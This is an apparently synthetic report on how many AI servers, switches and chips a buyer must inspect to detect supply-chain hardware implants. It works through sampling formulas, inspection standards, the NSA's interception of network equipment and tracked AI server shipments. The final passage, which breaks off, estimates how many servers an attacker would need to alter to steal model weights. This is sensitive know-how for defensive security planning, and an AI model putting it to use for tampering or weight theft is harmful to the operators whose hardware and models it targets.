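# Inspecting AI server and switch fleets at scale: sampling, cost and deterrence

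## What is inspected, and what current guidance requires

Hardware inspection in an AI data centre is the search for physical alterations to servers, network switches and their parts. The main worry is an implant, which is hardware that someone has secretly added or altered to gain access to a machine or control over it. Developers train large AI models on clusters, in which a fast network joins thousands of servers so that they work almost as a single computer. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Many people handle the servers before they reach the data centre, and some servers later leave it for repair. A buyer can't realistically take apart thousands of near-identical machines, so it has to decide how many to check, how closely to check them, and how much confidence to place in a clean result.

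A unit is one server, switch or replaceable part that an inspector can select. A fleet or delivery has N units. An attacker has altered k of them, and the inspector examines n. The detection probability d is the chance that the whole inspection programme finds at least one altered unit.

### The machines and how many there are

The usual building block is the eight-GPU server, called "HGX-class" after Nvidia's name for the board that carries the GPUs. One chassis holds eight GPUs under large heatsinks, the chips that link them, usually two CPUs, memory, drives, network adapters, fans and power supplies. Many of these parts have their own firmware, which is low-level software stored on the part and run beneath the operating system.

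Newer rack-scale systems spread the same functions over a whole rack. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, connected through nine switch trays. A technician can slide out one tray at a time, so the tray is the natural unit to inspect. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish the short-range network inside a rack from a second network that connects racks. The second network runs through separate switches, and an altered switch would handle traffic from many servers.

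The baseboard management controller (BMC) deserves close attention despite its small size. It is a service processor on the motherboard that lets administrators monitor, restart and troubleshoot a machine remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC works independently of the main operating system, can apply firmware updates and controls how the machine boots. Wiping the disks does not affect it. BMCs also share a management network, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise there can spread across a cluster. An attacker may therefore need to alter very few units, which would make them hard to find by sampling.

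The table gives rough counts for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The first three rows come from simple division. The last two depend on illustrative assumptions about the network, and real designs vary.

| Unit | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers | 12,500 | 100,000 ÷ 8 |
| Compute trays, if the cluster uses 72-GPU racks instead | 25,000 | four GPUs per tray |
| Switch trays in those racks | 12,500 | nine in each of about 1,389 racks |
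| Network switches between servers or racks | 3,900 | assumed: 128 ports each, three layers, full bandwidth throughout |
| Network adapters | 100,000 | assumed: one per GPU |

N therefore depends heavily on what the inspector counts. The same building holds 12,500 units or well over 100,000, and a clean check of the servers' main boards is weak evidence about adapters that nobody examined. Guo and Tomlinson described networks in July 2026 that must scale across tens of thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The largest operators have gone past 100,000, so the round figure used here is not extreme.

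### Between the factory and the rack

A typical unit starts as chips from a foundry, which another firm may package. An assembler solders them to boards, and a server manufacturer builds the chassis and loads firmware. An integrator may then fit the servers into racks and cable them. Freight carriers, customs brokers and warehouses handle the equipment before contractors install it. Once the cluster is running, failed parts go back to the vendor and repaired or replacement parts arrive, under a process called return merchandise authorisation (RMA).

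Somebody could alter a unit at any of these stages, but the stage affects how many units carry the alteration. A change to a chip design or a factory process appears in everything the line produces, which is mass compromise, with a large k. Someone with access to a pallet in a warehouse can reach only the boxes on it and would more likely pick a few. This is targeted implantation, with a small k. Repairs expose one part at a time, but they continue after any acceptance inspection, for as long as the cluster runs.

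In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worry particularly about the earliest stage, because an attacker who modifies the chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism. Guo and Tomlinson attribute the risk partly to intense demand for AI hardware, which they argue has rushed the industry into a high-volume, concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, customers also have less leverage in procurement because so few vendors sell the key parts. A customer who waits months for GPUs is in a poor position to insist on inspection rights at the factory.

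### Four levels of inspection

The lightest level is inventory and attestation. Staff match labels and serial numbers against the manufacturer's shipping records, and each device that can do so sends a cryptographic report of its identity and firmware. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) mentions hard-to-copy labels and verifiable serial numbers as ways to check hardware. A parts list also helps, and SecurityWeek reported on a US government framework for a "hardware bill of materials" that gives buyers and vendors a consistent way to name and describe components. Software can do much of this work on every unit, so n can equal N. These checks will expose a substituted or missing device, or firmware that doesn't match, but not an added component that takes no part in the report. For example, a genuine GPU can report accurately even if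 the management controller next to it has been altered.

Next, an inspector checks the seals, removes the cover and compares the inside with photographs or with a unit of known history. This can reveal an extra board, an unexpected cable, a component in the wrong place or signs of reworked solder. The inspector cannot see the GPUs beneath their heatsinks, the internal layers of circuit boards, the chips inside their packages or the contents of firmware. The comparison depends on the quality of the reference, and a genuine unit may not match it because manufacturers legitimately change suppliers and board revisions in the middle of a production run.

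X-ray imaging, either flat or three-dimensional, can reveal structure beneath those surfaces, such as an object between board layers, a component under another component, or unfamiliar wiring inside a package. Thick metal obscures the image, so the inspector may have to remove heatsinks first, which adds handling and some risk of damage. An X-ray image can't normally show what a chip does. If an attacker replaced a chip with one of the same shape and similar internal layout, the images might well match. The inspector again needs a trusted reference, and a reference from the same compromised production line would carry the same alteration.

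Destructive analysis is the most thorough level of inspection. A laboratory opens the chip package, strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer under a microscope and compares the result with the intended design. Only this level can directly expose a change to the chip's circuitry. The comparison needs design data that the manufacturer may refuse to share, and the laboratory still has to choose which of a server's many chips to examine. The analysis destroys the chip, so nobody can test a whole fleet this way, and the results are useful only for inferring the condition of the untested units. That inference is strong if the whole production line shares the alteration and very weak if somebody altered three servers in a warehouse.

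### Sensitivity and false alarms

Sensitivity, s, is the probability that inspecting an altered unit reveals the alteration. At s = 0.8, an inspector who examines an altered server will miss the alteration one time in five. Sensitivity depends on both the inspection method and the alteration. A visual check might have an s close to 1 for an extra circuit board and close to 0 for a modified chip, so a vendor's single sensitivity figure for "tampering" is not enough information. The direct way to measure s is to slip deliberately altered units into the queue and count how many the inspectors find.

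The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered units that an inspection wrongly flags. At this scale, even a low rate can overwhelm the programme with false alarms. Take an illustrative delivery with N = 12,500 and k = 5, where the buyer inspects every server with s = 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 1%. The inspection flags about 125 unaltered servers and, on average, four altered ones, so only about 3% of the alarms are real.

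The natural response is to examine flagged servers more closely, which removes most of the false alarms but reduces sensitivity somewhat. If the second examination recognises 90% of the altered servers that reach it, the combined s falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Another problem is that staff who have cleared a hundred harmless board revisions in a row will be tempted to clear the next one quickly.

### What the guidance asks for

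Other guidance builds on SP 800-53, and US government contracts often require it. Each of its controls leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control SR-10 covers inspecting systems or components for tampering. As Thiergart and colleagues quote it, an organisation may inspect at random, at a frequency it chooses, on indications of need, or by some combination of these. Indications of need include changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. The organisation also decides which equipment the control covers, so an operator could satisfy the text by opening two servers a year.

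*SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, a page on the third-party site myctrl.tools, which republishes the controls, lists SR-10 in the low, moderate and high security baselines. Stricter settings do not necessarily fill in the control's blanks. The site shows no specific values for the US defence department's cloud levels IL4 to IL6. NIST's explanatory text also applies the control to equipment removed from areas the organisation controls, which fits a part returning from repair better than a new server that has never been on the premises.

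SP 800-53 does address coverage elsewhere, in control SA-11, which deals with testing by a product's developer. SA-11 requires a stated "depth and coverage", and NIST explains coverage as the number and type of items assessed. This is close to requiring a sample size, but the organisation again chooses the value. The NIST (2025) revision of the catalogue concentrated on software updates and patches rather than hardware sampling.

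The SR-10 text in NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161, as copied on myctrl.tools, calls for inspecting critical systems and components before use and periodically afterwards, and for matching clauses in supplier contracts. It does not specify how many units to inspect before use or how often to inspect afterwards.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022) does give probabilities in one worked scenario, in which a fictional company swaps in cheaper routers that turn out to be inadequate. The company puts the chance of noticing before purchase at 30%, of noticing during testing at 40%, and of installing the bad routers at 30%. Testing therefore catches four in seven (57%) of the cases that reach it. The company's analysts assume the three probabilities rather than estimating them from a sample of routers. The routers are also merely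 unsuitable, whereas an implant's designer would try to get it through the test. Even in this easier case, the company concludes that no amount of testing alone could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The SL5 draft is the most ambitious of these documents and the closest to this report's subject. SL5 (Security Level 5) means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1, published in March 2026, for a non-profit task force as a set of additions to SP 800-53. They assume an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

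Two of its controls matter here. Under the first, SR-5(2), organisations assess a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the product works as specified, meaning that memory isolation keeps the host computer out, attestation produces valid proofs and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They suit flaws that every accelerator shares, since almost any sample will contain them, but an accelerator with an implant could pass all three tests.

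SR-10 covers the search for tampering. In it, Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically thereafter, with techniques such as radiography, material analysis and electrical testing. Here they don't mention a sample. Read literally, the requirement could mean X-raying all 100,000 accelerators repeatedly, which the drafters can hardly intend. If they do intend a sample, the draft gives neither its size nor a target for d, which is a serious omission against a billion-dollar opponent. An operator can't tell whether inspecting ten units would be enough to comply or whether it would take a thousand.

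The SL5 Task Force has since revised its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The June 4 update lists 43 controls in ten families and is still numbered version 0.1. The unchanged version number suggests the edits were modest, but the wording of any single control may have changed.

In NIST's draft for AI data centres, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson name hardware backdoors as a threat but leave the supply chain to a separate initiative and set no sample size or detection target. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft is voluntary, but expects it to influence procurement, as earlier NIST publications have. In September, NIST (2026) released further recommendations, which include verifiable components and verification methods that scale.

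A buyer who wants a target for d will have to set one, but SP 800-161 offers a method. In another scenario, about software, NIST gives its fictional company a 20% annual chance of a $350 million loss, which is an expected loss of $70 million a year, against a tolerance of $20 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the same figures described hardware implants and that finding one altered unit in time prevented the whole loss. The remaining expected loss would be $70 million × (1 − d), which falls to $20 million when d is about 71%. If the potential loss were ten times larger and the tolerance stayed the same, the buyer would need a d of about 97%.

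## A delivery of 12,500 servers: how many must be checked

In this example, a buyer receives 12,500 eight-GPU servers, enough for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If someone has altered k of the servers, the buyer wants inspectors to have a 95% chance (d = 95%) of finding at least one of them. The delivery and the target are illustrative assumptions. The example also assumes that one confirmed find is enough, because the buyer would then refuse the rest or open every server. Even with a perfect test, the number of servers to open, n, ranges from 29 to 11,875 in the cases below, depending only on k, which the buyer doesn't know.

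### A test that never misses

Suppose first that opening an altered server always reveals the alteration (s = 1) and that opening a clean one never raises an alarm. The buyer draws n servers at random, so that every possible set of n is equally likely. There are C(N, n) such sets, where C(N, n) stands for the number of ways to choose n things from N. A set misses the alterations only if all n servers come from the N − k clean ones, and C(N − k, n) sets do. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of a miss, so

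d = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. For example, suppose two servers out of ten are altered and the buyer opens three at random. There are 120 possible sets of three, and 56 of them contain only clean servers. The buyer therefore misses both altered servers 47% of the time, so d, the chance of finding at least one, is 53%.

The software company SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* uses this formula only when the sample represents a single lot of known size. One delivery of servers is such a lot. For a long series of lots, the usual model instead gives each item a fixed chance of being defective.

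A simpler version is good enough for most purposes. Any particular altered server escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the k altered servers escaped independently, the chance that all of them did would be that figure multiplied by itself k times, so

d ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

They aren't quite independent, because each altered server that escapes inspection leaves one fewer unopened place for the others. The approximation therefore understates d a little, which in this delivery leads the buyer to make at most one or two unnecessary inspections.

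Solving the approximation for the sample size gives n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)). For k = 5, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so the buyer must open about 45.1% of the servers, or 5,634. The table gives the smallest n that reaches 95% under the exact formula. Its last column shows d for a buyer who opens 2% of the delivery, or 250 servers.

| Altered servers, k | Share of delivery | n needed for d = 95% | n as a share of N | d if the buyer opens 250 |
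|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 11,875 | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 5,634 | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 3,235 | 26% | 18% |
| 125 | 1% | 295 | 2.4% | 92% |
| 1,250 | 10% | 29 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

If only one server is altered, the formula reduces to d = n/N, so inspectors must open 95% of the delivery to have a 95% chance of finding it. Each further altered server gives them another chance to find one, so going from one to five cuts the number they must open by more than half. At k = 1,250, one in ten servers is altered, and a sample small enough to inspect in a morning would probably include several.

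The number of inspections also depends on the target probability of detection, though less than on k. The previous section derived targets of 71% and 97% from a tolerance for financial loss. If five servers have been altered, a 71% chance of detection requires about 2,740 inspections and a 97% chance about 6,300. A buyer who wanted 99% would have to open 7,523 servers.

### Share and fleet size

Border inspectors who look for pests in shipments of fruit and timber have the same sampling problem, and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) publishes tables of sample sizes for them. In its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the sample needed to detect a 1% infestation with 95% confidence is 258 units for a lot of 1,000, 294 for a lot of 10,000 and 298 for a lot of 100,000. The sample grows by only 40 units as the lot grows from 1,000 to 100,000, and it stays at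 298 for larger lots.

If 1% of a very large delivery is altered, each draw has a 1% chance of hitting an altered server, however large the delivery is. The chance that 298 draws all miss is 0.99^298, or about 5%. For d = 95%, n is therefore roughly 3 divided by the altered share. That gives 300 for a share of 1% and 30 for a share of 10%, both close to the table. The rule overstates n when the sample is a large part of the delivery. For five altered servers it gives 7,500 instead of 5,634, because it ignores that each clean server opened raises the altered share among those left.

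If the number of altered units stays the same while the fleet grows, the required sample grows in proportion to the fleet. For lots with exactly five infested units, the same IPPC tables give a required sample of 45 in a lot of 100, 225 in a lot of 500, 450 in a lot of 1,000 and 2,253 in a lot of 5,000, or about 45% each time. An attacker who needs a fixed number of servers (the next section discusses how many) therefore benefits whenever the cluster expands, because the altered servers become a smaller share of the delivery.

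A requirement to "inspect 2% of servers" can mean a detection probability of 2% or of nearly 100%, as the last column of the table shows. IPPC also warns against fixed proportions, because they give different confidence levels for lots of different sizes. A promise of "95% confidence" has no meaning without the smallest k it applies to. A usable requirement would be something like "d of at least 95% if five or more units are altered", from which anyone can work out n.

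### Drawing the sample

The formula works wherever the attacker put the altered servers, whether they are all on one pallet or spread evenly through the delivery. Only the buyer's choice of which servers to check has to be random, and the buyer controls that choice.

That protection disappears if inspectors take whole pallets because unpacking them is easier. Suppose they open every server on a random 45% of the pallets, and the five altered servers are all on one pallet. They can find the altered servers only if they pick that pallet, so d is 45% rather than 95%, for the same number of servers opened. IPPC notes that clustered pests are harder to find, and recommends sampling each part of a lot separately where clustering seems likely. For servers, the parts might be shipments that travelled by different routes.

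IPPC also distinguishes random sampling from convenience sampling, where inspectors take the units that are easiest to reach, and haphazard sampling, where they try to pick at random without following a procedure. In haphazard sampling, nobody can tell how unconscious preferences shaped the choice. Neither method supports a figure for d. Inspectors can avoid both at almost no cost by using a random number generator to pick from a list of serial numbers. Taking every tenth server from a random starting point is easier to organise, but can give badly misleading results if the alterations follow a similar pattern.

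Targeted sampling is more tempting because the buyer may well have grounds for suspicion. Suppose 2,500 of the servers spent an unexplained week in a warehouse. If all five altered servers are among them, opening 1,126 of the 2,500 gives d = 95%, with about 4,500 fewer inspections than sampling the whole delivery would need. If the altered servers are all elsewhere, d is zero. A sensible buyer might concentrate on the suspicious batch and also inspect a smaller random sample of the rest.

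### When the test can miss

Real inspections miss things. An altered server now leads to a detection only if the buyer selects it, which has probability n/N, and the inspection then reveals the alteration, which has probability s. Multiplying the two and putting the result in place of n/N gives

d ≈ 1 − (1 − s·n/N)^k

When n = N, this becomes 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is the highest d that a single round of inspection can reach. With s = 0.5 and one altered server, d can't exceed 50% even if the buyer opens all 12,500. The next table gives approximate sample sizes for d = 95% at three levels of sensitivity.

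| k | s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,875 | out of reach (maximum d 80%) | out of reach (maximum d 50%) |
| 5 | 5,634 | 7,040 | 11,270 |
| 10 | 3,235 | 4,040 | 6,470 |
| 125 | 295 | 370 | 590 |
| 1,250 | 29 | 36 | 59 |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the sample. This hardly matters when k is large, since checking 59 servers is little work. But with only five altered servers, the buyer must open nine-tenths of the delivery instead of under half. Near the top of the table, where few servers are altered, improving the test therefore helps far more than enlarging the sample.

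Examining each server more than once can raise the ceiling. Two independent examinations at s = 0.8 would catch a single altered server 96% of the time. At s = 0.5, the buyer would need five examinations per server, or 62,500 in total, to reach 96.9%. These figures assume that missing an alteration once doesn't make it more likely to be missed again. A second inspector may notice an odd cable that the first overlooked through tiredness, but if the method can't detect a given kind of alteration, repeating it won't help. The formula for d has the same weakness because it assumes that missing one altered server doesn't make the inspectors more likely to miss the next.

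IPPC advises inspectors not to assume a perfect test and uses 80% sensitivity as an example. Its tables adjust for an imperfect test by multiplying the infested share by the sensitivity, which gives slightly too few units to inspect when k is small. With k = 5 and s = 0.8, the method in effect assumes exactly four altered servers that the test always recognises, and it gives n = 6,589. The true d for that sample is about 93.5%, because the test could miss three or four of the five. With k = 1, IPPC's rounding leaves no detectable units and the method gives no answer. These problems matter for servers, though not much for a container of oranges in which hundreds may be infested. The formula above avoids them.

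### What false alarms do to the sample

Checking the whole delivery with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 125 clean servers, as the previous section showed. Smaller samples produce fewer false alarms, but often still too many for the buyer to refuse a delivery after any alarm. If the buyer opens 295 servers, about three clean ones will trigger an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 95%, so this rule would reject nearly every delivery that nobody had tampered with. Even a sample of 29 would wrongly reject a quarter of them.

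The total number of alarms can reveal mass compromise, but not a handful of altered servers. If every tenth server is altered, a sample of 295 produces around 30 alarms instead of the three expected from a clean delivery. A sample of 5,634 from a clean delivery produces about 56 alarms, and chance moves that figure up or down by seven or eight. Five altered servers in the delivery would add two alarms on average, which is too few to notice in the total, so inspectors have to resolve every alarm individually.

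Errors in the second examination also increase the sample size needed. In the previous section's example, they lowered the combined s from 0.8 to 0.72, which raises the sample needed to detect five altered servers from about 7,040 to about 7,825.

The second examination must also rarely mistake a clean server for a bad one. If the delivery is clean, about 78 servers in a sample of 7,825 will still go on to that examination. To keep the chance of condemning a clean delivery to 5% or less, it can wrongly confirm only about one in 1,500 of the clean servers it receives. A visual comparison with photographs is unlikely to be that reliable, so the last stage probably has to be laboratory work on a few individual parts.

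IPPC considers it unacceptable to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. When an alarm holds up construction, it may be tempting to do this by declaring the first sample faulty. With a perfect test and d = 95%, accepting the delivery if either of two samples is clean nearly doubles the chance of a miss, from 5% to 9.75%.

### What factory sampling assumes

Factories have used acceptance sampling for decades, choosing sample sizes from printed tables, and a procurement department might reasonably use the same tables. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the basic plan as a pair of numbers, (n, c). Inspectors examine n items from a lot (a batch that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole) and reject the lot if more than c of them are defective.

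The choice of n and c depends on two defect levels. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a share of defective items that the buyer finds acceptable, and the plan should nearly always accept a lot that good. The lot tolerance is a higher share that the buyer finds unacceptable. The plan should give a lot that bad only a small chance of acceptance, usually 10%, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*.

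The best-known tables come from an American military standard, MIL-STD-105. The US Department of Defense published edition E, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, in 1989. After the military withdrew the standard, it continued as ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859 internationally. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the 2003 edition of Z1.4, reaffirmed in 2018, remains the current American version, and a revision will follow the new ISO one.

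Levinson, in the trade magazine Quality Digest, explains that Z1.4 plans give a lot at the AQL roughly a 95% chance of acceptance. The 95% therefore protects the supplier of a good lot. The buyer's chance of finding a bad unit can be far lower, though the two figures are easy to confuse.

A US agriculture regulation reproduced by Customs Mobile includes a plan with an AQL of 0.25%, under which inspectors examine 500 containers and accept the lot if they find three or fewer defects. If inspectors used this plan on the server delivery, and five units contained implants, the sample would include at least one of the five about 18% of the time. Even then, they would almost always accept the delivery, because rejecting it would require finding at least four of the five, which would happen about once in 80,000 such deliveries.

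Nobody designed the plan to catch spies, so this isn't a fair test of it, but it does show that the plan assumes a few defects are tolerable. The Department of Defense added that choosing an AQL gives the contractor no right to supply any defective item, yet the accept-or-reject rule still lets a few through. The lowest AQL in the military tables is also 0.01%, which is higher than the 0.008% that a single altered server in 12,500 represents.

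Zero-acceptance plans remove the most obvious problem by setting c = 0. The Department of Defense moved in this direction with *MIL-STD-1916*, under which one nonconforming item is enough to withhold acceptance. *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, an electronics standard listed by SAE, called plans with a nonzero c "no longer desirable" and emphasized lot tolerance. According to the publisher's description, the tables in ASQ's book *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans* give the consumer equal or better protection with less inspection than MIL-STD-105E.

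The container plan, which samples 500 items and accepts the lot if at most three are defective (c = 3), accepts a lot 10% of the time when about 1.3% of it is defective. A zero-acceptance plan gives the same protection with only about 170 items, but it rejects more lots that have few defects. A lot with 0.25% defective passes about 65% of the time, instead of 96%. A manufacturer of food tins might object to that, but a buyer looking for implants would want to reject those lots anyway.

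With c = 0, acceptance sampling and the search for implants use the same formula. The chance of accepting a bad lot is 1 − d, and the lot tolerance is k/N. A buyer could still go wrong by copying a lot tolerance suited to a factory. A tolerance of 1% at the usual 10% risk requires checking 228 servers from this delivery, which gives about a 9% chance of including at least one of five altered servers. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* says these plans are aimed at "creating the impression" that batches with any defective items are unacceptable. The IPPC states that allowing zero infested units in the sample does not mean zero tolerance in the whole consignment.

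The other assumption is that defects arise by chance. The military standard assumes that lots come one after another from a stable process, so last month's results help predict this month's. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) likewise covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. This describes defects in solder joints well. But an attacker has no average rate of tampering that inspectors can learn from earlier deliveries, and may tamper with one delivery and never tamper with another.

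This problem is worst for the rules that change the amount of inspection. Under MIL-STD-105E, a supplier with ten accepted lots in a row and steady production can qualify for reduced inspection. ISO's new edition also lets inspectors skip some lots entirely. Both rules make sense when quality drifts slowly, but when there is an attacker, a run of clean deliveries reveals little about the next one. An attacker who knows the rules could also wait until inspection is reduced.

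Acceptance sampling is meant to put pressure on producers as well as to find defects. ISO's scope statement for the 2026 standard describes the "economic and psychological pressure" that rejected lots put on the producer. That pressure works when the producer causes the defects and can fix them. It may persuade a server manufacturer to guard its warehouse better, but someone who tampers with a pallet in transit doesn't lose a contract when the buyer sends the pallet back. The later section on nuclear safeguards covers whether inspection can put pressure on attackers themselves.

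The Department of Defense did warn users about isolated lots. It told them to look up how likely a plan is to accept a lot at the defect level they care about, and to choose a plan on that basis. For a single delivery of servers with c = 0, following this advice means using the formula for d again.

### When the test destroys the unit

Every calculation so far assumes that the buyer keeps the servers it opens. With destructive analysis, n is also the number of chips the buyer loses. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) calculates that loss for batches in which some chips contain a "hardware Trojan", a malicious change to the circuit. It assumes that destroying an altered chip always reveals the Trojan, and that the buyer rejects the rest of the batch after finding one. Its target is d = 99%.

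For a batch of 100,000 chips with 50 altered (0.05%), the published estimate is that 8% must be destroyed. The hypergeometric formula gives 8,797 chips, or 8.8%. Destroying 8% would give a detection probability d of about 98.5%, slightly below the stated target.

Wu and colleagues' other two cases use a batch of 10,000 chips, although the percentages look as if they continue the first example. The same 0.05% is now only five chips. They put the loss at 58%, while the formula gives 6,018 chips, or 60.2%. For one altered chip, which they describe as 0.01% of the batch, they give 99%, which is exactly right. In the first example's larger batch, 0.01% would be ten chips and the loss would be about 37%.

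| Batch, N | Altered, k | Loss for d = 99%, as published | Loss for d = 99%, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 8% | 8,797 (8.8%) |
| 10,000 | 5 | 58% | 6,018 (60.2%) |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 9,900 (99%) |

The corrections are small and don't change the argument. They also show again that the number of targets matters, as well as their share. The first two batches have the same altered share, but the smaller one loses a far larger fraction of its chips because it contains five targets instead of fifty.

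The 12,500 servers contain 100,000 GPUs. If five of those GPUs had altered circuitry, a laboratory would have to destroy about 45,000 to have even a 95% chance of finding at least one (d = 95%). The remaining GPUs would fill little more than half of the servers.

Wu and colleagues conclude that nondestructive methods are needed when few chips have been altered. They also acknowledge that a careful attacker can hide a change from nondestructive imaging, and that comparing a chip's power use or timing with a model can fail to distinguish a small Trojan from normal manufacturing variation. Nondestructive methods therefore have a lower s than the tests they replace, whose s is close to 1, and they produce false alarms.

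Wu and colleagues' own proposal avoids sampling. They add circuits to the chip that check its outputs as it runs, so every chip is inspected continuously and n equals N. In a test chip built for data compression, the circuits detected 99.998% of simulated changes to the chip's logic, and they report no false alarms. The circuits increased chip area by 7.4% to 165%, depending on the design. They must be included in the design before manufacture, so a buyer can't add them to 12,500 finished servers.

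## Intercepted routers and tracked AI servers: when only a few units are altered

The buyer of 12,500 servers has to plan without knowing k. In two documented cases, US agencies picked out particular shipments in transit and added something to them. Nobody has published the number of units altered in either case, but the way the agencies chose the shipments suggests that k was small.

### Network equipment bound for Syria

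The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications for the US government. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (June 2010), an article by an NSA manager in an internal newsletter, describes how agency staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to surveillance targets ("SIGINT" is signals intelligence). Staff took the devices to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged them and sent them on to the buyer. A beacon contacts its operator once the device is running.

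The newsletter's example is equipment bought by the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, a state-run company. The NSA chose the equipment because of its buyer and because it knew the company would use it in its internet backbone. Several months later, after the equipment was installed, a beacon made contact, and the agency discovered that the device also gave it access to the company's mobile phone network, which it had never penetrated before. It began collecting records of who called whom and from where.

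An NSA slide (2013) describes a second operation, against a classified internet telephone network. The agency identified and tracked an order for equipment from a vendor in China, and a joint team intercepted the shipment overseas. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of leaked intelligence documents, adds that analysts had studied in detail how the target bought its hardware and expected to use that knowledge again.

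The public learned of these operations from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, not from an inspection. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter with a book in May 2014. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, told The Intercept he was puzzled that so few cases of altered firmware had surfaced. He thought either the industry was bad at finding firmware attacks and hardware implants, or attackers used them only in very tailored operations. In this report's terms, either s is low or k is small, and each makes sampling less effective.

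Cisco, the network equipment maker, believed that the intercepted shipments might include its products. In *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, Cisco denied that it helped any government weaken its products and asked governments not to interfere with lawful deliveries. Its chief executive, John Chambers, also wrote to President Obama. Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014) quotes his appeal for "rules of the road" among countries.

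Cisco concluded in its *Customer Recommendations* that the leak gave no information about particular Cisco products or how the implants worked, so it advised customers to harden their networks and watch for unusual traffic. Anyone who opened a router at that point wouldn't have known what to look for, or whether anything would be visible. The newsletter doesn't specify whether the beacons were extra components or altered firmware, and The Intercept describes NSA projects for firmware implants that an agency could install during an interception.

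### Trackers in AI server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carried the story, attributes it to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. The authorities chose shipments already under investigation that they considered likely to end up illegally in China. The shipments reportedly included Dell and Super Micro servers. According to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025), some trackers were as big as a smartphone and others were much smaller.

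A tracker reveals where a server goes but doesn't give anyone access to its data, so it isn't an implant in the sense used here. The case is still relevant because an agency that can hide a tracker in a server could hide something else there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*, a report on the chipmaker's response, lists shipping containers, the packaging of individual servers and the equipment itself as hiding places. An inspector who discards the packaging before the inspection would miss any trackers hidden in it.

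The evidence for this case is weaker than for the NSA's interceptions. It rests mainly on anonymous sources, and the government agencies concerned made no statement to Reuters. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers in its products, but that doesn't rule out the government having installed them.

Some recipients of the tracked servers, though, apparently found the trackers. Reuters' sources had seen images and videos of people removing trackers from servers, and court papers in a smuggling case quote a suspect telling others to check for one. These people had a strong reason to search every box, and some of the trackers were large, so their success is poor evidence that a routine inspection would find a well-hidden implant.

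Singling out a shipment doesn't require a government's powers. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026) describes thieves who break into the online accounts of freight brokers and carriers, then read cargo lists and shipping schedules. In Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* (2026), Keith Lewis of the freight security company CargoNet says the groups behind the largest losses are "trying to identify the right shipment". They steal equipment and don't alter it, but a spy could use the same records. Land Line also reports individual losses above $30 million. At about $3 million for a leading AI rack, that is about ten racks, or 180 compute trays if each rack holds 72 GPUs, possibly on a single truck.

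### How many units an attacker needs

The answer depends on what the attacker wants. Many attackers would mainly want the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

During training, the weights of a large model don't fit on one GPU, so software splits them across many. Some GPUs hold different layers, and others hold different parts of the same layer. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software also stores running statistics for adjusting each one. A model with one trillion weights would therefore need around 16 terabytes. An eight-GPU server with 192 gigabytes per GPU holds about 1.5 terabytes, so the model would need at least 11 servers, and more to leave room for intermediate results.

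Suppose a model is split across 16 servers, each holding a different slice, and the cluster runs about 780 such groups in parallel on different data. An attacker who relied only on the training servers would need at least 16 altered ones, one for each slice.

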